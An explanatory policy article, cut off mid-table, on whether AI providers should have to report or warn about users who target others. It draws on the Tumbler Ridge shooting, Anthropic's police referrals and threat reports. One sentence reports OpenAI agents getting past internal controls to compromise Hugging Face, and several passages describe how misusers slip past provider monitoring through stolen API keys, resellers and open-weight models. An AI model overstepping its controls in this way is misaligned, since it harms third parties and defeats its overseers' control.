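# Should AI providers have to report users who target other people?

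## The question and the terms it needs

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model for others to use, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Google with Gemini. Users' requests pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can see at least part of what they ask, and most providers run automated systems that look for worrying conversations. These systems sometimes flag a user who seems to be preparing to harm someone outside the service. Whether the law should require the provider to report such a user became a pressing political question in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by a person whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had earlier closed. The proposals since then borrow mostly from two older bodies of law. One requires banks to report customers they suspect of crime. The other, in force in most US states, requires therapists to act when a patient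 seriously threatens another person.

### One user and one small firm

Suppose a firm of forty people sells equipment to dentists. On Monday, someone asks a chatbot who runs the firm's accounts department and who has joined it lately. On Tuesday, the user asks which suppliers the firm pays and how often. On Thursday, the user asks which of the firm's computer systems anyone can reach from the internet. On Friday, the user asks for help with a message that would seem to come from one of the suppliers.

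Security specialists call this kind of information-gathering before an attack "reconnaissance". Most of it looks ordinary when each step is viewed alone. Every question before Friday could have come innocently from a salesperson, a job applicant or a student with an assignment, and even Friday's request could have come from a consultant the firm hired to test its staff. The provider has the whole week's requests in one account, but the firm has no sign of them because nobody has yet written to it or touched its systems.

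Suppose that on Thursday night the provider's software raises a flag, an automated signal that an account may be breaking the rules. On Friday afternoon an employee reads the conversations and concludes that the user is probably preparing a fraud. The employee can close the account without any new law. That stops the user on this service, at least until they open another account, but they can still use rival services or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with no provider watching. Closing the account also doesn't warn the firm the user is targeting.

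### Report, warn or protect

Lawmakers who want the provider to do more can choose among three obligations, which differ in who holds the information, and so in who can use it and who suffers when it is wrong. In each row, the firm is the target, meaning the person or organisation outside the service whom the user intends to harm.

| Obligation | Who receives the information | What the recipient can do | Whom a mistake harms |
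|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The police, or another body that the state designates | Identify the user, compare the case with others, investigate, arrest | Mainly the user, or someone whom the user impersonated |
| Notification duty | The target | Tighten its own defences | The user, if the warning names them; the target, which spends time and worry on nothing |
| Duty to protect | Whomever the provider reasonably decides to tell, which may be nobody | Depends on that decision | The user, if the provider overreacts; the target, if it does too little; the provider, which may then owe damages |

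A report gives the week's conversations to the police, who can get a court order for the user's identity and find out whether the same person has done this before. But they may well do nothing when the target is a dental supplier that has not yet lost any money. Mike German, a former FBI agent quoted in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint of a New York Times article, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police, who can do little with ones that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

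A mistaken report may send police to an innocent person. OpenAI has given this as a reason for restraint, saying that officers who turn up unannounced at a young person's door can do harm. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) called that concern "not entirely unreasonable" but objected to a company settling it alone. Police may also be sent to someone who isn't the user. Futurism asked how OpenAI would guard against "swatters", who make violent threats while posing as someone else so that armed police will raid that person.

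A warning goes to the party with the most immediate use for it. The dental firm could tell its accounts staff the same afternoon to confirm any change of payment details by telephone, and could ask its computer contractor to check the systems that interested the user. It could not find out who the user was unless the provider told it, and whether the provider should do so is a difficult drafting question. A warning that names the user is more useful, since the firm may recognise a former employee. It is also far more damaging to the user if the provider has misread the conversations, because the firm is free to confront the person, sue them or tell the rest of the trade. An anonymous warning does little harm to an innocent user, but the firm does not learn whom to guard against.

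A provider also has to know whom to warn. Lior (2026) observed in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that many threatening conversations with AI systems identify no victim. The hypothetical user named the firm, so this case is easy in that one respect.

All fifty US states already require companies to notify individuals after a security breach exposes certain types of personal information, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A breach notice comes from the company that suffered the breach and concerns a loss that has already happened. A warning from an AI provider would resemble this only in part, because the provider may have no dealings with the firm it warns, and the harm may never happen.

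The duty to protect comes from tort law, which lets one person sue another for harm. It originated in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty requires reasonable care but doesn't specify whom to tell. In the dental firm's case, closing the account might be enough, or a court might think that the provider should also have called the firm and the police. In California today, Lior notes, a therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and law enforcement.

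Because a court judges those steps only after somebody has been harmed, a provider under this duty has to guess in advance what standard the court will apply. The easiest response is to react to everything. Lior expects many false positives, because so many people use these systems and violent talk is common online, and most of the harm from those errors would fall on the people the provider has misread.

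### Bank-style reports and warnings are different proposals

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that lawmakers should make chatbot companies file suspicious activity reports as banks do. A suspicious activity report, or SAR, is a report that a US bank must file when it suspects a customer of crime. It goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, the government agency that collects such reports and passes them to investigators (FinCEN in the United States). The law keeps the report secret from nearly everyone else, including the customer and anyone the customer is about to defraud.

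Under that arrangement, the dental firm in the invented case would learn nothing over the weekend. It may get a call later, if an investigator reads the report and decides to ring. The state gains a pool of reports. One provider may have seen a user ask about the dental firm while another saw the same person ask about a dozen other small distributors. An agency that holds both reports can recognize a campaign where each provider saw only an oddity, which a firm that receives a single warning cannot do.

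The two can also conflict. A warning can undo the secrecy that protects an investigation, because a user who works at the dental firm, or has a friend there, may soon learn that somebody has noticed them. If a statute imposed both bank-style secrecy and a duty to notify without specifying which takes priority, the provider could not obey one without breaking the other.

Most American proposals from 2026 would have providers report to an authority. Marple wants providers to report the way banks do. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology*, Van Dort (2026) wants providers to send serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. Such a tipline would be a triage body, an agency that sorts providers' reports and forwards the serious ones to the police. Lior, unusually, gives warnings to victims the same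 standing as warnings to the authorities.

### Trigger, precision and gatekeeper

A duty's trigger is the level of evidence at which the duty begins. In the invented case, a low trigger would require the provider to act on Thursday night, when the software raised its flag. A higher trigger would not require action until Friday, when an employee had read the conversations and the user had asked for the false message. Some duties begin only when the provider has "actual knowledge", which includes what it knows but not what it could have found by looking.

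Precision is the share of flags or reports that are correct. If a provider reports a hundred users and five were planning harm, the precision of its reports is 5 per cent.

Precision tends to be low when the thing sought is rare, even if the detector is very good. The Star put OpenAI's weekly users at 800 million. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in a million of them is preparing to harm somebody, and that the automated system catches nine in ten of these people and wrongly flags one in ten thousand of everybody else. The system would then raise 720 correct flags and about 80,000 wrong ones, a precision of just under 1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would still leave about eleven wrong flags for each correct one.

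So a small difference in the wording of a trigger can have large effects. Van Dort would have providers send the tipline whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat. At the invented rates, the tipline's experts would have to read some 80,000 cases. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, prefers a narrow duty that begins only after a system has flagged a user and humans have reviewed the flag. Most of the wrong flags would then stop at the provider, along with any correct ones its staff misjudge. Lior concedes that reviewers at AI companies are not clinicians and that even clinicians predict violence badly. Van Dort argues that experts at an independent body should make that judgment instead of the companies. Neither writer offers figures for how well either kind of reviewer would do.

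A gatekeeper is a party that does not commit the wrong but can detect or block it because the wrongdoer needs its service. Banks are a standard example, since large sums of stolen money are hard to move without one. An AI provider fits the definition less well. The person asking about the dental firm could have used a search engine for Monday's and Tuesday's questions and an open-weight model for the rest. The provider may therefore be much better placed to notice the plan than to stop it. That is a reason to tell somebody about the plan, and also a reason not to expect too much from closing accounts.

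### Self-harm, and harm by the model itself

A user who may take their own life raises a separate problem, because there is no outside target to warn and the natural recipients of a report are a crisis line, a relative or a doctor. Lawmakers have moved faster on this problem. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington among the states that enacted laws on companion chatbots this year, and includes crisis intervention for users who express thoughts of self-harm among the measures in such legislation.

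Some users endanger both themselves and others. The soldier who set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself, and the blast injured seven bystanders. A user like that belongs with those who target others, even if he also harms himself.

Reporting harm done by a provider's own model is also a separate issue from reporting users. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had got past internal controls and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No user had targeted Hugging Face, and a duty to disclose such an event would require the provider to report itself. Merken and Scarcella found no broad federal requirement of that kind. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would create one. According to PYMNTS, it would give companies seven days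 to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents involving their systems.

The two kinds of disclosure overlap at one point, since the chat logs in a report on a user also show what the chatbot answered. Marple thinks this is partly why OpenAI hesitates to volunteer such reports. A report about the dental firm's enemy, for example, would include any help the model gave.

### The legal starting point

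In the common-law countries, which include the United States, England and all of Canada except Quebec, people have no general duty to rescue strangers or warn them of danger. Someone who watches a stranger drown may be contemptible but is usually not liable. The main exceptions cover people who created the danger and people in a special relationship, such as a parent with a child or an employer with an employee. *Tarasoff* widened the list of relationships. By 2009, about ten US states had statutes requiring bystanders to call for help in some circumstances, though the authorities rarely apply them.

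Many civil-law countries, mostly in continental Europe and Latin America, start from the opposite rule. Germany and France punish people who fail to help someone in danger when they could do so safely. Those laws are meant for emergencies such as a car crash or a collapse in the street, and the dental firm's trouble on Friday afternoon is not much like either. Denmark's penal code comes closer to the firm's case. It requires a person who learns of a planned crime against human life or well-being to do what they can to prevent it, including telling the authorities, unless acting would mean particular danger or sacrifice.

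As of December 2026, US federal law sets no general duty on AI providers to report dangerous users, though they must report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. For other threats, Van Dort explains, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to give customers' data to the government, except in emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious physical injury. Disclosure is optional even then. The exception would not cover the dental firm, because the firm stands to lose money. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires certain online services to alert the authorities to suspected threats to life, but that requirement would not cover the dental firm either.

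Canada, where Tumbler Ridge made the question urgent, has so far proposed that companies disclose their own practice. Bill C-34 had not become law by 19 October 2026, when the government tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill bears on constitutional rights. The text that the Parliament of Canada published at first reading would require operators of regulated chatbot services to file a plan with a new regulator. The plan would set out the criteria, "if any", by which the operator decides whether to notify the police that a user may kill or seriously injure another person, and how often it has notified them. An operator with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The bill would also allow later regulations on users who express an intention to commit such acts, and those might go further.

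On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, urging them to voluntarily refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting law enforcement to users who indicate a plan to harm others. Each provider decides such cases under its own rules.

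## What AI providers see of a planned attack, and what they do about it

AI companies have no general law to follow on dangerous users, so they have built their own procedures. Those that have described them follow much the same steps. Software flags an account, an employee reads the conversations, and the company may close the account. The company then decides whether to tell the police, the target or nobody. Most of what outsiders know about that decision comes from a few cases in the news and from reports in which the companies chose what to include.

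### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI built part of its current system after the Las Vegas explosion on New Year's Day 2025. Five days earlier, the soldier responsible had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy supplies along his route, and which phones he could activate without giving personal details. According to The Star, an OpenAI investigator looked him up only after the police had named him. The company then set up an internal messaging channel called AutoInvestigator, where an alert appears when monitoring software flags a user as moving towards something dangerous.

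Employees then read the conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that software can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user intends. A reviewer may dismiss the flag, pass it on for a closer look, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence. If the offence justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to close all the user's accounts immediately. The user can appeal.

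Decisions to ban a user and to call the police rest on different evidence. A reviewer can usually tell from the conversation alone whether somebody broke the company's rules, but needs other information to judge whether that person is going to hurt anyone. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, told the New York Times that his team looks at where the user lives, what they have posted on other platforms, and whether they seem to have the means to carry out the threat. Zadig and others on the team used to work in law enforcement.

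Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator who wants bank-style reporting, thinks a reviewer can learn more from a chatbot conversation than from a search, because a search about bombs reveals almost nothing about the reason for it. But he also said that some people look dangerous in a chat and aren't, such as fiction writers, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent realistic threats to see how the chatbot responds. He said his team's reports to the police while he was at OpenAI were mainly about child-exploitation material.

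### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been discussing gun violence. She lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in the Canadian Rockies. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it and banned the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before taking her own life.

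O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, who had called the company to a meeting two days earlier. According to the letter, a human reviewer had considered whether the user broke the rules and whether the case warranted referral to the police. OpenAI did not refer it because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

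Both adjectives had to apply. The shooting was more than seven months away, so the reviewers may well have been right that nothing was imminent. A test of imminence works for somebody who writes that they are on their way to a school, but it works badly for a person whose interest in violence lasts for months, especially when the company bans the account and can no longer monitor them.

OpenAI had not entirely lost its view of Van Rootselaar's activity, because she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company discovered the account after the police released her name, as its system for catching banned users who return had missed her. O'Leary did not give the account's dates or describe what Van Rootselaar wrote there, so it is unclear whether the account would have strengthened the case for a referral.

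O'Leary also wrote in the letter that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago". The company changed them because a user may be about to commit an attack without ever having discussed its target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the newer criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

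Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the outlet asked when the change took effect and got no answer. The date matters because "several months" before late February would put the change before the shooting. In that case, OpenAI had a standard that called for a referral while Van Rootselaar was still alive, and apparently did not apply it to accounts it had banned under the old one. The letter does not commit the company to reviewing past bans, though O'Leary did promise direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how sensitive the software is.

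David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called these promises "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum threshold for reporting, saying the companies could not be trusted to set their own. Bill C-34, which came later, would require them to disclose their criteria. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Eby said the apology was necessary but "grossly insufficient". By then, the family of a girl the shooter had seriously injured had sued the company.

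Eby has also said that the shooting could have been prevented, but that is hard to establish. Newswav's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that Van Rootselaar already had a history of mental health contacts with the police, so a referral in June 2025 would have reached a force that knew her. Officers who had dealt with her might have taken a report about gun violence more seriously than one about a stranger. They might also have visited, found no specific plan, and left. Because OpenAI did not refer her to the police, we can't know what they would have done.

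### The referrals Anthropic has made

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made at least three police referrals between August and November 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the first, drawing on a report in the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him.

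Three and a half days is a long time if the threat was real. Amodei at least had a company security team around him for the weekend, which a stranger named in a chat would not have had. Boguslaw notes in the magazine *The American Prospect* that Anthropic also refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy. The company accused a man of threatening murder but withheld the evidence that would have let the police judge how serious he was.

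In the second case, a Florida woman told Claude early on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in The Next Web's *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (2026), monitoring software picked up the messages, human reviewers read them because they were so severe, and the reviewers contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home. She told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings.

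In the third case, a man in Namyangju, near Seoul, lost his temper with Claude's answers on 24 November and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026) reports that officers traced him through his internet address and went to his flat on 2 December. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) adds that a tactical unit attended in case of an emergency. The police found nothing dangerous and closed the case.

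One of these people has a felony charge, one had not been charged at last report, and one had a tactical unit outside his home over an angry joke. Nobody has shown that any of them had a real plan. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often Anthropic's referrals are right, and cases that end in a police raid are more likely to make the news than those that end in a phone call. Brinsa, who doesn't think Anthropic should have stayed quiet, points out that AI companies face real threats. Days after the August messages, guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed.

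All three users made their threats openly. Two threatened Anthropic and the third threatened a sheriff's office, so the company was either protecting its own staff or warning the police about a danger to themselves. These cases differ greatly from the one where somebody is quietly researching a small dental supplier's accounts department. The known referrals give little idea of how Anthropic would treat a threat to someone with no connection to it.

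Boguslaw objects to the whole practice. He writes that Anthropic now routinely reports threats to police departments around the United States and follows some individuals over time through what it calls a "person-of-interest process". He regards this as policing speech before anybody has committed a crime. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published what it may do but not who decides, how quickly, or by what standard.

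### What the policies allow and what the companies count

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows the company to give personal data to law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Because this includes harm to property, a fraud that empties a small firm's bank account could qualify, though it falls outside the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. The policy permits these disclosures but does not require them, and a user who reads it cannot work out which conversations would lead to a report.

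OpenAI's threshold is narrower. In February 2026 the company described it as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Fraud, data theft and most computer intrusions would not meet that threshold, even if the reviewer were certain about them.

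Both companies publish figures on their dealings with the authorities, but the figures leave out the cases at issue here. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026. For the previous half-year, OpenAI counted ten and gave data in response to one. Officials make emergency requests when they already suspect somebody, whereas the company initiates a referral, so Tumbler Ridge would not have appeared in this count even if OpenAI had called the police in June.

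Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests. *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (BeauHD, 2026) quotes Tom's Hardware, which pointed out that the report also omits the company's own referrals to law enforcement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the number of users it has referred for threatening violence. OpenAI does publish the number of reports it makes about child abuse material, which the law requires. It sent 126,597 to the national CyberTipline in the first half of 2026. After Tumbler Ridge, O'Leary promised Canada further work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", and publishing a count of users referred for threatening violence would be an easy first step.

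### What providers see of break-ins

Providers have published most about computer intrusion. Anthropic (2025) credits its dedicated Threat Intelligence team with the investigations in its August 2025 report. Particle News' *Anthropic details AI driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude* summarises the best-known case in that report, in which one attacker used Claude against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms, the largest of them more than $500,000. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, is about a Chinese state-sponsored group. The newest and longest of these reports, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was published in September and covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

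| Operation | Organisations targeted | Whom Anthropic told |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion by one attacker (Particle News) | At least 17 | Partners and authorities, who received technical indicators |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage (Anthropic, November 2025) | About 30, with a handful of successful intrusions | Affected organisations "as appropriate", and authorities |
| Russian espionage (Anthropic, September 2026) | More than 20 | Authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" |
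| Extortion by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group (same report) | Many, including about 200 customers of one breached software company | Authorities, industry partners and victims |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha (same report) | About 50 | Authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" |
| Lone French-speaking activist (same report) | 42, of which the activist got inside at least 14 | Authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" |

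The numbers in the table come from the September cases, which Anthropic warns "aren't typical misuse". But the cases do show that a provider can see who the targets are, sometimes before anyone has attacked them. In the Russian case, Anthropic's investigators found the names of organisations in the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as in its live operations. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system was not yet in use.

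Anthropic doesn't always detect attacks in time. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month. One of the suspected ShinyHunters attackers worked for roughly three weeks through an account key stolen from a victim. For most of the other operations, Anthropic doesn't say how long the misuse went on before it was discovered, which is what a lawmaker would most want to know.

Attackers now move much faster than investigators can. Some of the breaches in the September report took two or three hours from first access to data theft, while in the 2025 espionage case Anthropic needed ten days after detection to map the operation, banning accounts and notifying organisations during that time. A warning on the tenth day only tells a company about a past breach if its data has already been stolen, but it could be the first sign of trouble for a company the attackers haven't reached yet, and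 might give it time to respond.

The table's last column shows how much discretion Anthropic keeps. "Affected" organisations could mean all thirty targets in the 2025 case or only the handful that the group broke into. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic contacted victims to help repair the damage. Its account of the Changsha group mentions bans and extra monitoring but no warnings to targets, though Anthropic may have given some. Anthropic also doesn't explain what makes telling somebody "appropriate".

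The number of such cases is small enough that fuller reporting looks feasible. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Reporting every one to an authority would have meant about sixteen reports a week. Anthropic had already judged these accounts malicious, however, and a duty triggered at an earlier stage would produce many more reports.

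In February 2026, OpenAI described a small set of accounts, probably from China, that had asked for information about people in the United States, online forums and the locations of federal buildings, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). They also asked for guidance on face-swapping software. Most of these questions would look harmless from a single user, and OpenAI had little reason to ban the accounts until it connected several of them. Google's threat intelligence group has likewise described government-backed hackers using its Gemini model to research possible targets.

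### What providers miss

A provider sees only what users do on its service. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, described in Anthropic's September report, did most of the planning for an influence operation offline before sending Claude any request. Anthropic found the operation only after a tip from an outside research project, All Eyes on Wagner. The company acknowledges that once the material is circulating, it has to rely on public reporting and other platforms' data to follow such an operation.

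Business customers can negotiate terms under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. Software may still check each request as it arrives, but a reviewer can't look up what the same user asked earlier. In the dental firm's case, a reviewer could judge only Friday's request, without seeing Monday's.

A provider may also not know who the user is. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a code that works like a password and identifies the customer to bill. A thief who uses another company's key looks like that company to the provider. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys, so his traffic was mixed with that of their owners. If a provider had reported the account holder, it would have named a victim of key theft as the suspect in an attack on someone else.

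Resellers similarly make it hard to tell who is using a model. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's finding that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had quietly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had submitted surveillance footage of a person. Anthropic could see the footage, but the account that sent it didn't belong to whoever was doing the surveillance, and the person in the footage might be impossible to identify.

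Finally, users split their work among services and leave when one becomes inconvenient. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company has seen banned users and others move to open-source models after its safeguards got in their way. In Mali, a consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles files on people from mobile phone data. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the government ran the system on other models, where Anthropic could no longer see it. This is a reason for providers to tell someone before or when they ban a user, since they will learn nothing afterwards.

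### How often a report would be right

A low threshold looks obviously right in light of Van Rootselaar's case and reckless in light of the South Korean one. Neither case is much help in estimating how many errors there would be across all of a provider's users once human reviewers have checked the software's flags. That takes some arithmetic, and the rates in the following examples are all invented because no provider has published real ones.

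Suppose a provider has a billion users, and one in a million of them is planning violence. Its software catches 90 per cent of those thousand people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. That gives 900 correct flags and about a million wrong ones. Human reviewers then keep 80 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, which leaves 720 people who are planning violence and about 10,000 who aren't. If the provider reported all of them, about 7 per cent of its reports would be correct.

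The reviewers in this example are extremely good, since they throw out 99 of every 100 false alarms. Reviewing a million flags at ten minutes each takes about 167,000 hours, a year's work for more than eighty people. The reviewers still dismiss 180 people who are planning an attack, and the software never flagged another 100.

Looser criteria of the kind OpenAI adopted would recover some of those 180. If reviewers then kept 95 per cent of the correct flags but also 3 per cent of the wrong ones, they would pass on 135 more real cases and about 20,000 more false ones, or roughly 150 more innocent people for each additional planner. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on what happens to those 150, because a quiet check of police records would barely affect them, while a tactical unit on the landing, as in Namyangju, would affect them a great deal.

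| Invented example | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, software only | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Violence, after strict human review | 720 | About 10,000 | 7% |
| Violence, after looser human review | 855 | About 30,000 | 3% |
| Security work, flags only | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| Security work, flags with a named live target and no sign of permission | 7,200 | 2,475 | 74% |

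Research on expert prediction gives little reason to expect that better-trained reviewers would do much better at predicting violence. *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) followed patients for six months after they had visited a psychiatric emergency department. Of the patients whom clinicians had thought might become violent, 53 per cent did, compared with 36 per cent of similar patients who had raised no such concern. The clinicians therefore did only modestly better than chance overall, and no better than chance with female patients.

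Structured questionnaires, which score a person on known risk factors, have a similar record. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined studies covering nearly 25,000 people. The tools for predicting violence identified about 92 per cent of those who went on to be violent, but also marked as risky about 64 per cent of those who did not. Of the people they marked, 41 per cent later committed violence. That share was so high mainly because violence was already common in the groups studied, such as prisoners and psychiatric patients.

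A provider's users are a very different group. An expert using a tool of that quality on the 10,720 people left after strict review would keep about 660 of the planners and 6,400 of the others, raising the share of planners from 7 per cent to about 9. Human review improves precision almost entirely by throwing out novels, jokes and song lyrics, and judging which of the sincere-sounding people are dangerous would add very little.

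Predictions from chat logs might be more accurate than this, because a clinician usually works from an interview and a file, whereas a provider may have the user's own account of a date, a school and a purchase. Precision should be much higher when a user has named a target and has a weapon, which is presumably why OpenAI's original test looked for signs of planning. But no published study seems to have tested how well anybody can predict violence from conversations with a chatbot. And some attackers will never write those details down, as OpenAI conceded when it loosened its criteria.

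A flag for computer intrusion is more likely to be correct than a flag for a planned killing. If a million accounts do security work and 1 per cent of them are attacking somebody, software that catches 80 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, a precision of about 14 per cent before human review. Most of the difference arises because attackers are far more common among people who do security work than would-be killers are among all users.

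The provider can also check whether the user is working on a real organisation's live systems without any sign of permission, which often settles whether the flag is correct. If that were true of 90 per cent of the correctly flagged accounts and 5 per cent of the wrongly flagged ones, 7,200 attackers and 2,475 innocent users would remain flagged, a precision of 74 per cent. An intruder may carry out parts of the crime through the model, so the provider can judge conduct as well as talk, whereas somebody planning a shooting only talks to the chatbot about it.

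The words "any sign of permission" are hard to apply. Companies hire testers to break into their systems, and many offer rewards to outsiders who find weaknesses, so a legitimate tester may name a live target and have no contract to show the chatbot. Some criminals also do legitimate work. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A reviewer reading that account could find genuine reward payments and conclude that the user was honest. The provider could ask the company that owns the systems whether it had given anyone permission to test them.

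## When the law should make a third party police a wrongdoer

The law normally holds the person who does the harm responsible. A reporting duty would also place responsibility on AI providers that did no harm but could foresee it, so it needs its own justification. Legal scholars developed most of the arguments before chatbots were widely used, when writing about accountants, banks and internet companies. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might still be able to prevent it. Much of the later writing starts from his answer.

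### Refusing service and disclosing misconduct

Kraakman defines a gatekeeper as someone who disrupts misconduct by withholding cooperation. For example, an auditor can refuse to sign false accounts, and the company can't easily raise money without that signature. Kraakman distinguishes gatekeepers from whistleblowers, who disclose misconduct to someone else. In everyday use, the word "gatekeeper" covers both banks that turn customers away and banks that report them.

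An AI provider can act as a gatekeeper or a whistleblower. OpenAI acted as a gatekeeper when it closed Van Rootselaar's account, and it would have been a whistleblower if it had called the police. A reporting duty would require providers to be whistleblowers, a role that gatekeeping theory fits only loosely.

Refusing service works only when the wrongdoer can't get the same help elsewhere. Disclosure can work even when the wrongdoer never needed the service, as long as they used it and whoever receives the information acts on it. An honest user who is mistakenly banned loses a subscription and perhaps some work, which is much less harm than a mistaken report can do.

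*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes a hybrid scheme that Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed for corporate wrongdoing, modelled on the rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers such as lawyers and accountants would have to report clients they suspect of wrongdoing. They would not have to do anything more to stop the wrongdoing, but their existing liabilities would remain. Under the same scheme, an AI provider would satisfy the new duty by filing a report, but a victim could still sue it under existing law.

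Kraakman did not think that the ability to help was enough to justify liability. Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, lists his conditions:

1. Punishing wrongdoers directly does not deter them well enough.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.
4. The gatekeeper can reliably prevent it.

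### Strict liability and the honest customer

If a third party owes a duty, lawmakers still have to decide whether it is liable for every harm or only for harm that it knew about or carelessly missed. Economists tend to favour strict liability, under which a defendant pays however careful it was, because somebody who profits from a risky activity and also pays for all its damage will weigh the two and take sensible care. Hamdani (2002) objected in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that an internet service provider would pay for the damage without receiving most of the benefit, which goes to its users.

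His worked example is a website of photographs, one in ten of which infringes copyright. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, and each infringing one that stays up costs the liable party 1,000. Two screening tools each cost 20 per photograph. Tool A catches half of the infringing photographs and never removes a legal one. Tool B catches 60 per cent but also removes a tenth of the legal ones.

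| Screening | Net value per photograph to an owner who hosts the site and is liable | Cost per photograph to a hosting company that is liable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
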